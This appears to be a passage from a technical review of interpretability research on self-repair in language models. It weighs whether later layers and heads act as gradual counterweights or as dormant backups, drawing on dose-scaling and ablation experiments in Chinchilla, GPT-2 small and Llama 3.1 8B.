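Counterweights explain why Chinchilla's late MLP layers and the two GPT-2 heads that work against the right name lower the right answer's logit in a normal run, and why they lower it less when another component is replaced. They can also explain backups that already contribute a little in normal runs, as those in GPT-2 small may do, if that contribution grows gradually as the signal from the name movers weakens.

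A truly dormant backup, by contrast, would have no effect in normal runs and would not react to small changes in the core, but would become active once the core's signal fell far enough. Chinchilla's attention layer 20 could contain either this kind of backup or a gradually inhibited one, because McGrath and colleagues' full replacements cannot distinguish between the two.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher could vary the core slightly in both directions, for example between doses of 0.8 and 1.2, and record the later components on each prompt. A counterweight should oppose the core more at 1.2 than at 1, while a dormant backup should stay inactive at all of these doses. The researcher could then remove the core's signal completely and see whether inactive components start to contribute. Freezing the normalisation factor throughout would rule out rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues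 did not test doses above +1. They accept that their results do not rule out a real backup, which would be a component that has almost no coupling in the normal model and becomes active only after a replacement.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on whole layers. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to output a vector partly opposed to the one from the layer before, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. In Llama 3.1 8B, they scaled one layer's output from zero to twice its normal size before passing it to the next layer. The opposition grew nearly linearly with the size of the output. A counterweight would produce this pattern, but a backup that only switches on after a failure would not.

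In some layers, especially early ones, completely removing the output made the next layer write in the same direction as the missing vector. A line with a negative slope and a positive contribution at dose 0 would produce this result, but weaker opposition alone would not. Patrawala and colleagues warn that such an extreme change may also trigger an unrelated form of self-repair. They measured the directions of vectors, not the effect on answers. They also found no consistent opposition between adjacent layers in GPT-2, so this mechanism cannot explain the backup heads there.

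Work on damaged inputs provides weaker evidence. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted or altered words in prompts and studied when models still gave the right answer. They moved the internal vector in steps from its normal value to the one produced by the damaged prompt, and compared the change in output with a linear prediction. By the final layer, the prediction's errors were about six to eight times larger when the model failed than when it recovered. The response was therefore closer to linear when the model recovered, which fits gradual adjustment better than an abrupt switch. But Garg and Beck distinguish this recovery from self-repair, because the network can use the undamaged words and all of its components still work normally.

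The dose experiments cover a narrow range of behaviour. Apart from the GPT-2 test, they used one true/false task and measured the output only at the position where the model answers. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for other tasks, especially those requiring longer answers. They also selected the 81 units for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays does not show how common either type is in the rest of the network.
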